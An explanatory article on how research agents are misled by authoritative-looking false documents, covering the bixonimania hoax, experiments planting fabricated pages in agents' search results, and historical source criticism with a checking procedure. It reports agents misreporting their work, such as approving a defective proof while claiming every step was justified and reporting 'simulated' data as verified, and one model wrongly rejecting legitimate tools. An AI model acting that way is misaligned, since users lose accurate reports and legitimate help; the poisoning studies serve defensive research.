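# Training research agents to catch internal inconsistencies in authoritative-looking sources

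## What a research agent does and how official-looking documents mislead it

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer or report over many steps. Some of the documents it relies on look official but contradict themselves, or rest on sources that are all copies of the same claim. Historians deal with such material through source criticism, which means asking where a document comes from and whether to believe its contents. Teaching this to an agent means training it to notice when a document contradicts itself (an internal inconsistency), look for the original source of a claim, and tell the user what it found. The case of an invented eye disease illustrates the problem.

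### The bixonimania case

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up a disease with her team. They named it bixonimania, listed pink eyelids as a symptom and blue light from screens as a cause, and described it online in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review). She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. She gave the fake lead author a fake university because, she said, universities rank highly as sources.

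The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), has the layout of a medical paper, with an ethics approval, an accuracy figure of 92 per cent and ten references. But its results section includes the words "this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The listed funder is "the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", and in the acknowledgements the authors thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), is a trial report on "fifty made-up individuals", and its title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design" (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial).

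Chatbots were soon repeating the disease as fact. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024, taken from Chris Stokel-Walker's 2026 report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini gave excessive blue light as its cause. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and others were about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania after ruling out conjunctivitis and allergies. As Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, OpenAI's ChatGPT told *Nature* in March 2026 that the name was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it treated the disease as real.

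By then the disease had also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), a real condition involving dark circles around the eyes. Its discussion section states that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint. It adds that research on the mechanism was underway, although the preprint's abstract says only that further research "is warranted".

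*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief attributed the retraction to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server took down *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it, according to the paper's withdrawal statement.

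### What the chatbots may have seen

The evidence does not show that the chatbots read a paper with "made up" in its results section and believed it anyway. Apart from the pun in the second title, every plain warning is in the body of the papers rather than the abstracts. A system that received only a title and an abstract, which is often all that a search result supplies, would have seen a tidy summary of a rare disorder.

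One number is weak evidence for this. The Nurse.org article *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the AI search engine Perplexity told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had the condition. The first preprint gives a rate of 1 in 90,000, and only in its abstract. The evidence is weak because the blog posts may have included the figure too, and it is unclear whether Perplexity or the news site turned the rate into a headcount.

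The dates further limit which documents the chatbots could have used. The first preprint went online on 26 April 2024 and the second on 6 May, so no April answer can rest on the second, and only answers from the last five days of April can rest on the first. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April. It is a weak source, but if the date is right, Copilot could have used at most the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström's explanation relies on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But training and releasing a model usually takes months, so answers that came this quickly more likely drew on live search.

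The published accounts also lack a comparison in which chatbots were asked the same questions about a fake disease with no papers behind it. Chatbots sometimes invent meanings for unfamiliar words, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the effect the preprints caused. The accounts don't include a count of how often the chatbots answered correctly, either.

The journal article linked to the full preprint, which mentions "made-up individuals", and still got through review. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, attributes the spread among scientists to "human researchers relying on AI-generated outputs". Smithsonian magazine infers that the scientists had not read the preprint. Either or both explanations may be true, but neither the article nor the retraction notice contains any evidence of how the reference got there.

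The case shows that a false claim can pass peer review even when the cited source contains its refutation, and that several chatbots repeated the same claim as medical fact. It doesn't show how much the official framing contributed, meaning the features that make a document look authoritative, such as an institution's name, a reference number or the layout of a paper. As separate evidence that framing matters, *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* mentions a study in which 20 language models elaborated on false medical information more often when it looked like a clinical document than when it looked like a social media post.

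### How the agent works

A research agent answers a question by searching and reading in a loop, whereas a chatbot can answer from what it learned in training. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a list of results, usually with a title, an address and a line or two of text for each. The model chooses a few to open, and the software around it supplies the text of each page, often cut to a maximum length or condensed by another model. The model then takes notes, decides what is still missing and searches again. It writes the final report after anywhere from a few rounds to a few dozen. It may work mostly from its notes at that stage, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

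Some text is lost each time material passes from one step to the next. A warning in a paper's results section can affect the report only if it appears in the search result, remains after the text is cut, and gets into the notes. A headline figure usually makes it through all three steps because it is what the user asked for.

Search is a common point of failure. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes how Mirac Suzgun and colleagues used questions about the daily news to test six models with web search. The models mostly answered correctly, and their errors usually came from finding unhelpful articles. A false document that ranks well is a harder problem than an unhelpful one, because it is on topic and contains a direct answer, so the search appears to have succeeded.

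Developers can change an agent's behaviour by changing the model or by changing what it reads. Retrieval changes what the agent reads by adding outside text to the model's input when it answers, without altering the model itself. Western University's *Using Web Search and Memory Functions to Make Your Chatbot Experience Safer* gives the standard account, in which the chatbot turns the question into a query, runs a search, opens the documents and turns them into an answer. The guide describes the original proposal as connecting a model to "a verified knowledge base", but nobody has verified the open web.

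Fine-tuning on examples changes a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers collect pairs of a situation and the response they want, such as a page with a wrong percentage and an answer that points out the error, then adjust the weights to make that response more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples but may not learn the general habit of checking for errors. For instance, a model trained on fifty examples of catching wrong percentages may still miss an impossible date.

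In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers do not supply an answer to imitate, so the method suits long searches, where nobody could write out the ideal series of queries in advance. But the agent learns whatever raises the score. If the score depends only on the final answer, an agent that happened to copy the right number scores as high as one that checked it.

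### The port notice

Suppose a user asks what share of containers failed inspection at a certain port, and the agent finds a notice from the Office of Port Statistics. Both the office and the notice are invented, which makes the example easier to reason about than a real case because everything wrong with it is known from the start. The notice has a dated heading, a finding with figures, a reference to an article in the *Harbour Review*, also invented, and a line labelled "SHA-256". SHA-256 is a standard way of computing a hash, a short string derived from a file that in practice changes if the file changes.

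| What the notice contains | What is wrong with it | What a reader needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The heading "Tuesday 14 March 2025" | That day was a Friday | A calendar |
| Inspections "completed in June 2025" | June 2025 lay in the future on the date in the heading | The notice alone |
| 37 failures among 412 containers, given as 11 per cent | 37 ÷ 412 = 0.0898, which is 9.0 per cent | Arithmetic |
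| A "SHA-256" of 62 characters | A SHA-256 hash written in the usual way has 64 | The format of the hash |
| No file attached | Nobody can compare the hash with anything | The notice alone |
| A reference to the *Harbour Review* | The article's only source is the notice | The article |

A reader who knows nothing about ports can spot most of these flaws in the notice itself, though the wrong weekday and the length of the hash require a little general knowledge. The reference looks like ordinary support in the notice, and only a reader who opens the article discovers a circular citation, a chain of references that leads back to the claim it should support. The first bixonimania preprint has a milder version of this problem, since one of its ten references points to the team's own blog.

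Other falsehoods cannot be detected from the document alone. If the port's inspection log recorded 52 failures, the figure of 37 would be false, but rereading the notice would not reveal it. A more careful forger could also change the weekday to Friday, move the inspections to February, correct the percentage and add two characters to the hash. The notice would then pass every internal check, even though the office named on it does not exist. When internal checks do find a conflict, they do not show which statement is wrong. With 45 failures among 412 containers, 11 per cent would be correct after rounding, so the mistake may be in the count rather than the percentage.

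Both kinds of flaw occur in the bixonimania papers. *Bixonimania* divides fifty participants into two groups in its abstract, but a later table lists fifty in each group. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* mentions "millions of images" in its abstract and "limited training data" in its discussion, and it dates a study by Wright to 2023 in the text but 2022 in the reference list. A careful reader with the full text could catch all of these errors without medical training. The abstracts also contain errors, but catching those takes outside knowledge. Both abstracts put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The second also mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types are numbered I to VI. An agent with only the abstracts would therefore have needed some knowledge of physics or dermatology to become suspicious.

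### Where the agent can fail

Suppose the agent tells the user that 11 per cent of containers failed inspection. This claim is wrong, or at least unsupported, and the user can't tell from it how the agent got the figure.

The agent may never have read the flawed passage. Perhaps the search result showed the percentage and the agent did not open the page, or the software cut off the text before the counts. Practice in arithmetic would not help this agent, which needs to open the page and read all of it.

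The agent may instead have read the passage without noticing the flaw. It had both numbers, 37 and 412, but copied the percentage beside them. Current models can easily do the division, but the user had asked for a figure, the notice contained one, and the task did not require the agent to check it.

An agent can also notice a flaw and still put the 11 per cent figure in its report. It might note that the percentage looks too high but neither recalculate it nor look for the inspection records. Or it might search for a second source, find the *Harbour Review* article and count that as confirmation.

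Finally, an agent can act on the flaw without telling the user. It does the division and writes 9.0 per cent, citing the notice without mentioning the mismatch. That figure matches the printed counts, but the user does not learn that the counts are in doubt or that the notice describes inspections in the future.

The chatbots of April 2024 are at least as likely to have never read the warnings as to have read them without noticing. ChatGPT's changed answer in March 2026 could mean that it recognised the hoax on one day and missed it on another, or that its searches returned different pages. Telling such explanations apart requires a record of which pages the system opened, what text it received and what it wrote along the way. Training requires the same record. A score based only on whether the report avoids "11 per cent" would penalise an agent that never saw the counts as much as one that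 saw and ignored them, and it would give full marks to an agent that wrote 9.0 without comment.

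## How research agents now handle false documents that look credible

In 2026 several teams ran experiments that included a comparison missing from the bixonimania case: agents' answers with and without the fake documents. They placed false documents where an agent would find them, asked an ordinary question, and counted how often the agent stated the falsehood as its own conclusion, which is called adoption. In two of these experiments, a single false document misled the agents more than half the time on average.

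### One false document among the search results

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a public set of tasks for agents that write long reports. They built a system, MisKnow-Agent, in which a language model invents a false answer to each question, with figures, and writes documents that support it. One question is how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The invented answer is that a chemistry program, Gaussian 23, has a new keyword that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3 per cent, and has been adopted by 92 per cent of research groups in the field.

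Each document's supposed publisher is a world-famous institute, a regional one, or an obscure blog or forum, and its text takes the form of a research paper, a news article, a blog post or a short social media post. The model that wrote the documents was instructed to write equally well at every level of authority, so that little besides the publisher's name and web address would change.

Before the experiment, five language models with web search checked whether the central claim of each document was real. The researchers sent a document back for rewriting if even one model accepted its claim, and kept only the 5,933 documents that all five classed as misleading. They also checked every false conclusion by hand against authoritative sources. Because of this selection, the models' check doesn't measure how often models catch false documents in general. It does rule out the simplest explanation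 for the agents' errors, that the models had no way to find out the claims were false. Three of the five checking models also powered the agents that later adopted the same claims.

The agents tested were DeerFlow and WebThinker, two open-source systems, each running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The researchers inserted the documents into the agents' search results and published nothing online. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it just quoted the claim or called it uncertain.

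None of the reports reached the false conclusions when there were no false documents. A single false document raised the share to 54.7 per cent, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. More documents making the same claim had little further effect (61.0 per cent with three and 58.3 per cent with five). The position of the false documents in the search results also made little difference, with rates of 66.2 per cent when they came first and 64.5 per cent when they came last.

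Official framing had a larger effect. The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial research agent. The figures are for up to three false documents per question, except in the last row.

| False documents | Open-source agents, average adoption (%) | Gemini Deep Research, adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper from a high-authority publisher | 61.0 | 54 |
| Paper from a medium-authority publisher | 57.7 | 46 |
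| Paper from a low-authority publisher | 46.2 | 8 |
| Blog post, high authority | 53.0 | 41 |
| News article, high authority | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5 | 28 |
| One paper only, high authority | 54.7 | 27 |

The gap between papers and social media posts (23.5 points for the open-source agents) is wider than the gap between famous and obscure publishers (14.8 points). Zhu and colleagues conclude that looking like a paper is the stronger cue. But in their design, length varied with style. Papers ran to 1,200–2,000 words, blog posts to 700–1,100, news articles to 450–800 and social media posts to 120–300. Adoption follows the same order. Blog posts misled the agents more often than news articles did, which is odd if the agents were responding to prestige. Some of the apparent effect of style may come from the amount of supporting detail.

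The Gemini column isn't strictly comparable with the other column because the researchers could not alter Gemini's search results. They instead supplied the documents as local files and left Gemini's own web search on. An agent may treat a file from the user differently from a page it found itself.

Timing had the largest effect. The share of reports that adopted the false documents' conclusion was 40.5 per cent when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5 per cent when they appeared only in the last search before writing. An agent that meets a falsehood early goes on to read other pages, which may contradict it or displace it from the notes. WebThinker adopted the conclusion much less often than DeerFlow with early exposure (27.7 against 53.3 per cent) but slightly more often with late exposure (87.7 against 83.3 per cent), so its early advantage probably came from the extra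 reading rather than better judgement when writing.

Similar overall rates can also result from different failures. WebThinker adopted the false conclusion on 50 per cent of tasks with Qwen3.5-397B and 55 per cent with Intern-S1-Pro. With Qwen, it retrieved a false document on 98 per cent of tasks and adopted the conclusion on about half of those. With Intern, it adopted the conclusion on 76 per cent of the tasks where it retrieved a false document, and its overall rate was close to Qwen's mainly because it retrieved one on only 72 per cent of tasks.

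Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which without them adopted between 60 and 76 per cent of the false conclusions, depending on the model. First, they added a paragraph to the user's question instructing the agent to treat retrieved material as unverified, to base important claims on primary sources or on independent reliable ones, and to qualify or drop the rest. This reduced adoption to between 37 and 57 per cent. Second, they had another agent, running on the same model, search for evidence on each claim in the finished report. With this check alone, adoption ranged from 20 to 58 per cent. With both defences it ranged from 15 to 62 per cent, and for Intern-S1-Pro it was higher with both (62) than with either alone (57 and 58). The checking agent searched the same polluted results, so it could find the false document again and treat it as support.

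### A false summary beside the true records

Some of those invented conclusions are hard to refute. For example, few web pages state that a chemistry program lacks a certain keyword. *DRNoise* (2026) avoids this problem by guaranteeing that evidence for the right answer is always available.

It consists of 100 hand-written tasks. One asks which supplier both held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single true document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate expiry dates and delivery records, which together point to Brindle Components. A second set of records, from the accounts department and the gate log, points to the same firm. Each agent answers every question twice, and the only change the second time is one document added to the searchable collection. For this question, the added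 document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication.

The main measure is conditional deference, the share of questions an agent answers correctly without the false document but answers with the planted falsehood when the document is added. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct without the false summary (%) | Correct with it (%) | Conditional deference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
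| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Qwen3-32B has the lowest deference, but that figure rests on only about 13 questions per run, because the model could rarely answer correctly in the first place. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 make a fairer comparison. They do equally well on the clean collection but differ by 16 points in deference, so a model's skill at finding answers doesn't determine how easily it is misled. MiroFlow, a different research agent running on GPT-5.4, fell from 70 to 22 per cent correct, so the problem isn't limited to one agent's software.

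Part of the problem was that GPT-5.4 searched less when the false summary was present. It averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records in 16 runs, down from 45. In all 100 runs with the false summary, it retrieved that summary and at least one true record. It switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 questions, and it had retrieved a complete set in only 10 of those runs.

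Stopping early explains only some of the failures. The researchers examined three failed runs. In one, the agent quit after two searches, when the records it had seen were still compatible with either answer. In another, the answer had to be a branch office whose battery was online in June, but the agent named one after retrieving a record that listed its battery as under maintenance. In the third, the agent named a supplier, Rook Machining, after twice retrieving a record of a shipment due at 11:30 and received at 12:06. That run took nine searches, four more than the successful run without the false summary. The researchers chose these runs to illustrate different failures, so the runs don't show how common each failure is.

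GPT-5.4 could do the reasoning involved. When the researchers skipped the search and gave it all the records directly, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false summary and 91 with it. Even with the summary included, then, it correctly answered at least 59 of the 68 questions on which the searching agent was misled (68 + 91 − 100 = 59).

Instructions helped more when they described the kind of false document the agent would meet. In the run used for these tests, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 questions correctly without added instructions. A general reminder to verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching raised this to 28 and lowered conditional deference from 84.0 to 69.1 per cent. A more specific instruction warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to trust the underlying records where the two conflict.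 With it, GPT-5.4 answered 67 questions correctly and deference fell to 19.8 per cent. A stricter version, which required at least two supporting records, did about as well (64 correct, 21.0 per cent). The result with the general reminder is more realistic, because an agent in ordinary use doesn't know in advance what kind of falsehood it will meet. The gap between 28 and 67 suggests that GPT-5.4 can do the right check but often doesn't work out from general advice which one it needs.

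*DRNoise* also varied the source of the false answer. Deference was 54.3 per cent for a hedged post on an anonymous forum, 84.0 per cent for the trade review and 82.7 per cent for an official audit report. Zhu and colleagues likewise found a larger drop between medium and low authority than between high and medium. These results suggest that agents are less easily misled by an obscure source, but that a highly authoritative source misleads them little more than an ordinary professional one.

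### How stopping early leads to false answers

*DRNoise* includes a mathematical model of how a competent agent can fail this often. Suppose the agent has already seen a false answer, and disproving it would take *m* further steps. Before each step the agent stops with probability *s*, and if it stops it gives the false answer. It gets through all the steps with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*, so

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

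In the port notice example, the agent sees "11 per cent" in a search result. To find the error, it must open the notice, read as far as the counts, and divide 37 by 412. If it has a 0.2 probability of stopping before each step, it completes all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and ends on the false answer 49 per cent of the time. That figure would rise to 74 per cent with six steps, or fall to 27 per cent with three steps and a stopping probability of 0.1.

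In the model, the same agent is always right when the false document is absent, because it finds no ready-made answer to stop at and keeps going until it has worked one out. An agent can therefore score perfectly on clean material and still have a high rate of false answers when false documents are present. Allowing more searches doesn't help, because an agent that stops early leaves some of its searches unused.

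Real searches often turn up nothing useful, so the fuller version of the model includes failed searches. If half of searches make progress, then in each round the agent stops with probability 0.2, advances with probability 0.4, and otherwise tries again from the same stage. It is twice as likely to advance as to stop, so it eventually clears each stage with probability 2/3 and all three with probability 8/27, or about 30 per cent. Even with unlimited searches, it would give the false answer in the other 70 per cent of cases.

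These numbers are illustrative, since the researchers did not estimate stopping probabilities from their agents' behaviour. The model proves only that such a gap can arise this way. The simple formula also assumes that an agent that reaches the disproof always uses it, but two of the three runs they read closely contradict this. The model can be extended to include agents that find the disproof and still give the false answer. GPT-5.4 gave the false answer 8 per cent of the time when given all the records. If the agent in the port example did so equally often after finding the disproof, its total rate of false answers would rise from 49 to 53 per cent.

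### Why chatbots did better against state propaganda

A test using false stories already in circulation gave a much more favourable result. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots rejected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. The first page of results from a search engine left the falsehood unchallenged more often than the chatbots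 did, and the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the result. A muddled answer counted as a failure. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, a report that called a claim uncertain would not have counted as adopting it.

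A likelier reason is that the web already contained the answers. NewsGuard had researched all 15 stories, and other fact-checkers and reporters also investigate prominent false stories about a war. By contrast, nobody had written a rebuttal of an imaginary software keyword. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

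NPR also asked the chatbots directly about the false claim. "Did this happen?" is a request to check a claim, much like the one Zhu and colleagues gave their five checking models. In the agent experiments, nobody mentioned the claim beforehand, and the agents came across it mid-task as the answer to a different question. NPR also had no control over what each chatbot read, so some of the successes may have come from searches that never returned the propaganda. By contrast, all 100 GPT-5.4 runs retrieved the false summary.

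The favourable result has limits even for current affairs. NPR tested only in English. When it asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, DeepSeek supported the false figure with an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Microsoft's Copilot cited a site in a fake news network. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on them, so publishing a correction doesn't always fix chatbots' answers.

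### Newer models, and agents with no warning

The agents in the two main experiments ran on models that competing models had surpassed by autumn 2026. Later tests show some improvement, though it depends heavily on the task.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested 13 models on 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top ten search results with fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service. The share of answers endorsing it ranged from 0.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged 13.4 per cent. Hidden instructions to the agent worked 0.3 per cent of the time, and a single page with forged institutional credentials worked 14.2 per cent of the time. A chain of three pages, in which a review cited the first page and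 a forum post cited both, worked 37.2 per cent of the time. Models seem to have learned to ignore hidden commands much better than they have learned to doubt evidence. A warning prompt lowered the endorsement rate for all three models that received it, in the best case from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent.

A low rate can also come from rejecting true information. Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, and gave them only genuine search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly denied that the assistant or its add-ons were legitimate in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly in all 10, but when the researchers planted pages about a fabricated add-on, it recommended installing it all 10 times.

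Newer models did not do better on a harder version of this test. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added 770 false pages about invented brands to about 72,000 real web pages. They wrote the false pages at three levels of sophistication, from bare assertions to pages with ratings, certificates and test reports. The table shows how often three of the ten models recommended an invented brand after coming across it.

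| Model | Bare assertion (%) | Elaborate evidence (%) | Bare assertion, with a warning (%) | Elaborate evidence, with a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |

Much of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.0 per cent, and the later Claude Opus 4.8, at up to 51.6 per cent, comes from the design of the tests. Bi and colleagues count faint praise such as "worth considering" as a recommendation and exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the brand. A single percentage for how easily a model is fooled would be hard to interpret without these details.

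The researchers recorded whether an agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page from outside the planted set. Without a warning, agents did so in about 2 per cent of runs. With one, they did so in 17 per cent and processed a quarter more text on average. As the false pages became more elaborate, the rate of checking stayed at 17 per cent, but recommendations of the invented brands rose from 28.6 to 38.6 per cent. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped. For Kimi-K3 without a warning, it cut the rate of such recommendations from 47.8 to 38.1 per cent.

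A similar failure occurs in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) gave agents routine hospital work in which one document contained an error, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body. Even with fixed rules and a second language model checking each action, 17.4 per cent of these cases ended in a high-severity error. The agents opened the altered document in 83 per cent of the runs that ended in a serious error and in the same proportion of those that did not, so opening it did not predict whether an agent would go wrong.

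In the study with the lowest adoption rate, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write rulings on real US Supreme Court cases. They altered one side's argument so that it misstated a procedural fact, usually the lower court's decision, and left the correct record in the same folder. Only 2.9 per cent of rulings repeated the error as fact. The task was easier than *DRNoise* because the record stated the truth outright, the folder was small enough to read through, and anyone asked to act as a judge has reason to doubt what the lawyers on either side say.

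Success in that test also doesn't always mean that a model noticed the error, because a ruling that never mentioned the disputed fact counted as a success, as did one that corrected it. The same models were much less careful with other people's caveats. When they wrote committee reports from witness evidence, they left out both of the limitations the witness had given for 20 to 65 per cent of the claims they cited, depending on the model. Readers of those reports would not learn that a finding was provisional or came from a small sample.

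### Contradictions the agent had already read

In most of these experiments, the evidence against a false claim is outside the document that makes it. Zhu and colleagues instructed their generating model to make each false conclusion internally consistent, and the trade review about Orison Fabrication is also internally consistent but contradicts delivery records. The experiments therefore test only indirectly whether agents detect internal inconsistencies, by showing how rarely an agent checks anything once it has an answer.

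*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives reason to doubt that agents do better with internal flaws, even though these take no further searching to find. The study examined failed runs of agents on long tasks. In 68 of them (72 per cent), the agent had received evidence against its mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. Of those 68 runs, the agent acted on the evidence in only 7, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged the conflict but carried on in 19. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed a conflict and recovered.

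*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing how agents handle a flaw within a single document. The researchers gave a model a file containing a mathematical proof with one defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the bad step correctly in its report, replacing the weaker condition on the page with the one the standard argument requires, without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step was justified, although the defective step was the only one in the file with no justification beside it, an omission that can be seen without knowing any mathematics.

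The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the model recognises a familiar argument and reconstructs it instead of checking what is written. The same habit could explain a report that gives the port notice's failure rate as 9.0 per cent without comment.

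## Checking dates, figures and statements inside one document

Human readers also tend to accept what they read and pass it on. In *Introduction to the Study of History*, a French manual for young historians, Langlois and Seignobos (1898) compared learning to read critically to learning to swim, which requires suppressing the instinctive movements that would drown a person. Critical reading, they wrote, "is not a natural habit; it must be inculcated". They recommended that historians draw up a list of questions in advance and ask them of every document. An agent can work through such a list too. The method is older than their manual, and its most famous success dates from 1440.

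### How Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is written as a decree by the Roman emperor Constantine, who ruled in the early fourth century. In it he thanks Pope Sylvester for curing his leprosy and gives the pope and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Someone forged it, probably in the middle of the eighth century. At least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth.

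The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked the decree in his *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (translated into English by Christopher Coleman in 1922). When he wrote it, Valla was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, whose claims to Italian territory had brought him into conflict with the pope. Valla therefore had a reason to want the decree to be false, but his readers could check most of his arguments themselves.

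One of Valla's best arguments against the Donation of Constantine needs almost no outside knowledge. The decree places the pope above the bishops of four great cities, including Constantinople, but later has Constantine announce that he will build a city in his own name at Byzantium. That city is Constantinople, so the decree treats it as both an established bishop's seat and a city not yet built. A port notice has the same fault if it describes inspections as "completed in June 2025" under a heading from March of that year.

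Other arguments concern anachronisms, which are words, objects or customs from the wrong period. The decree lists "satraps" among Constantine's nobles, but Rome used that title for its own high officials only from the mid-eighth century. It describes the emperor's diadem as a crown of gold and gems, but a diadem in Constantine's time was a band of cloth. It makes the clergy of Rome consuls, although there were only two consuls at a time. A reader has to know some Roman history to see these errors.

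Valla also used evidence from outside the document. He owned Latin-inscribed coins of Constantine and later emperors, and he knew of no coin that a pope had issued as ruler of the West. Ancient historians describe emperors governing the western provinces after the supposed gift, and none mentions a pope taking over.

Not all of these arguments have held up. Roger Pearse, an amateur, went through them one at a time in *The Donation of Constantine* (2001) and judged the core of them sound. But one relies on another forged document, and several allow an innocent explanation. For instance, a copyist may have garbled the passage with the satraps, and a secretary could have supplied the biblical phrases that a newly converted emperor was unlikely to know. Pearse found no such excuse for the consuls. The case against the decree survives the loss of a few arguments because it contains so many slips,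 and a defender would need a separate excuse for each.

### Whether a document is genuine and whether it is right

Langlois and Seignobos divided source criticism into external and internal criticism. External criticism covers whether a document is what it appears to be, including who wrote it, when and where, what sources the author used, and whether copying has changed the text. Internal criticism covers whether a reader can believe the contents, including what the author meant, whether he believed it himself, and whether he was in a position to know.

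The names are confusing because much of the evidence for external criticism is inside the document. For example, the word "satraps" is in the text of the Donation, but it matters because it shows when the author lived. An internal inconsistency can bear on who wrote a document or whether its claims are right. The wrong weekday in the port notice might make a reader wonder who wrote it, and the wrong percentage casts doubt on the finding.

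A document can be genuine and still be wrong. Langlois and Seignobos warned that "authentic" describes only a document's origin, although people respect the word enough to stop questioning the contents. They even thought official rules encourage small falsehoods. They wrote that nearly every report of proceedings is slightly wrong about the day, the hour, the place, or the number or names of those present, because the writer has to show that everything followed the rules. People also guess when they fill in forms about matters that don't interest them. Some of the port notice's errors are therefore of a kind found in genuine paperwork.

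For the same reason, the manual advises against sorting documents into good and bad and then believing everything in the good ones. Any statement in a document may be false while the others are true. In a record of a sale, for example, the historian should examine the date, the place, the seller, the buyer, the object and the price one by one. Precise detail isn't a sign of accuracy either, since a liar can invent details as easily as anything else. The false documents that Zhu and colleagues planted contained plenty of precise detail.

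### A procedure for an agent

These rules translate into steps that an agent can follow with any document:

1. Fetch the full text, and list every date, figure, name and cross-reference together with the sentence it comes from.
2. Put the events in order, and check that nothing described as finished comes after the date of writing.
3. Recompute weekdays, totals and percentages with code, allowing for rounding.
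4. Compare the summary with the body, the tables with the text, and the citations with the reference list.
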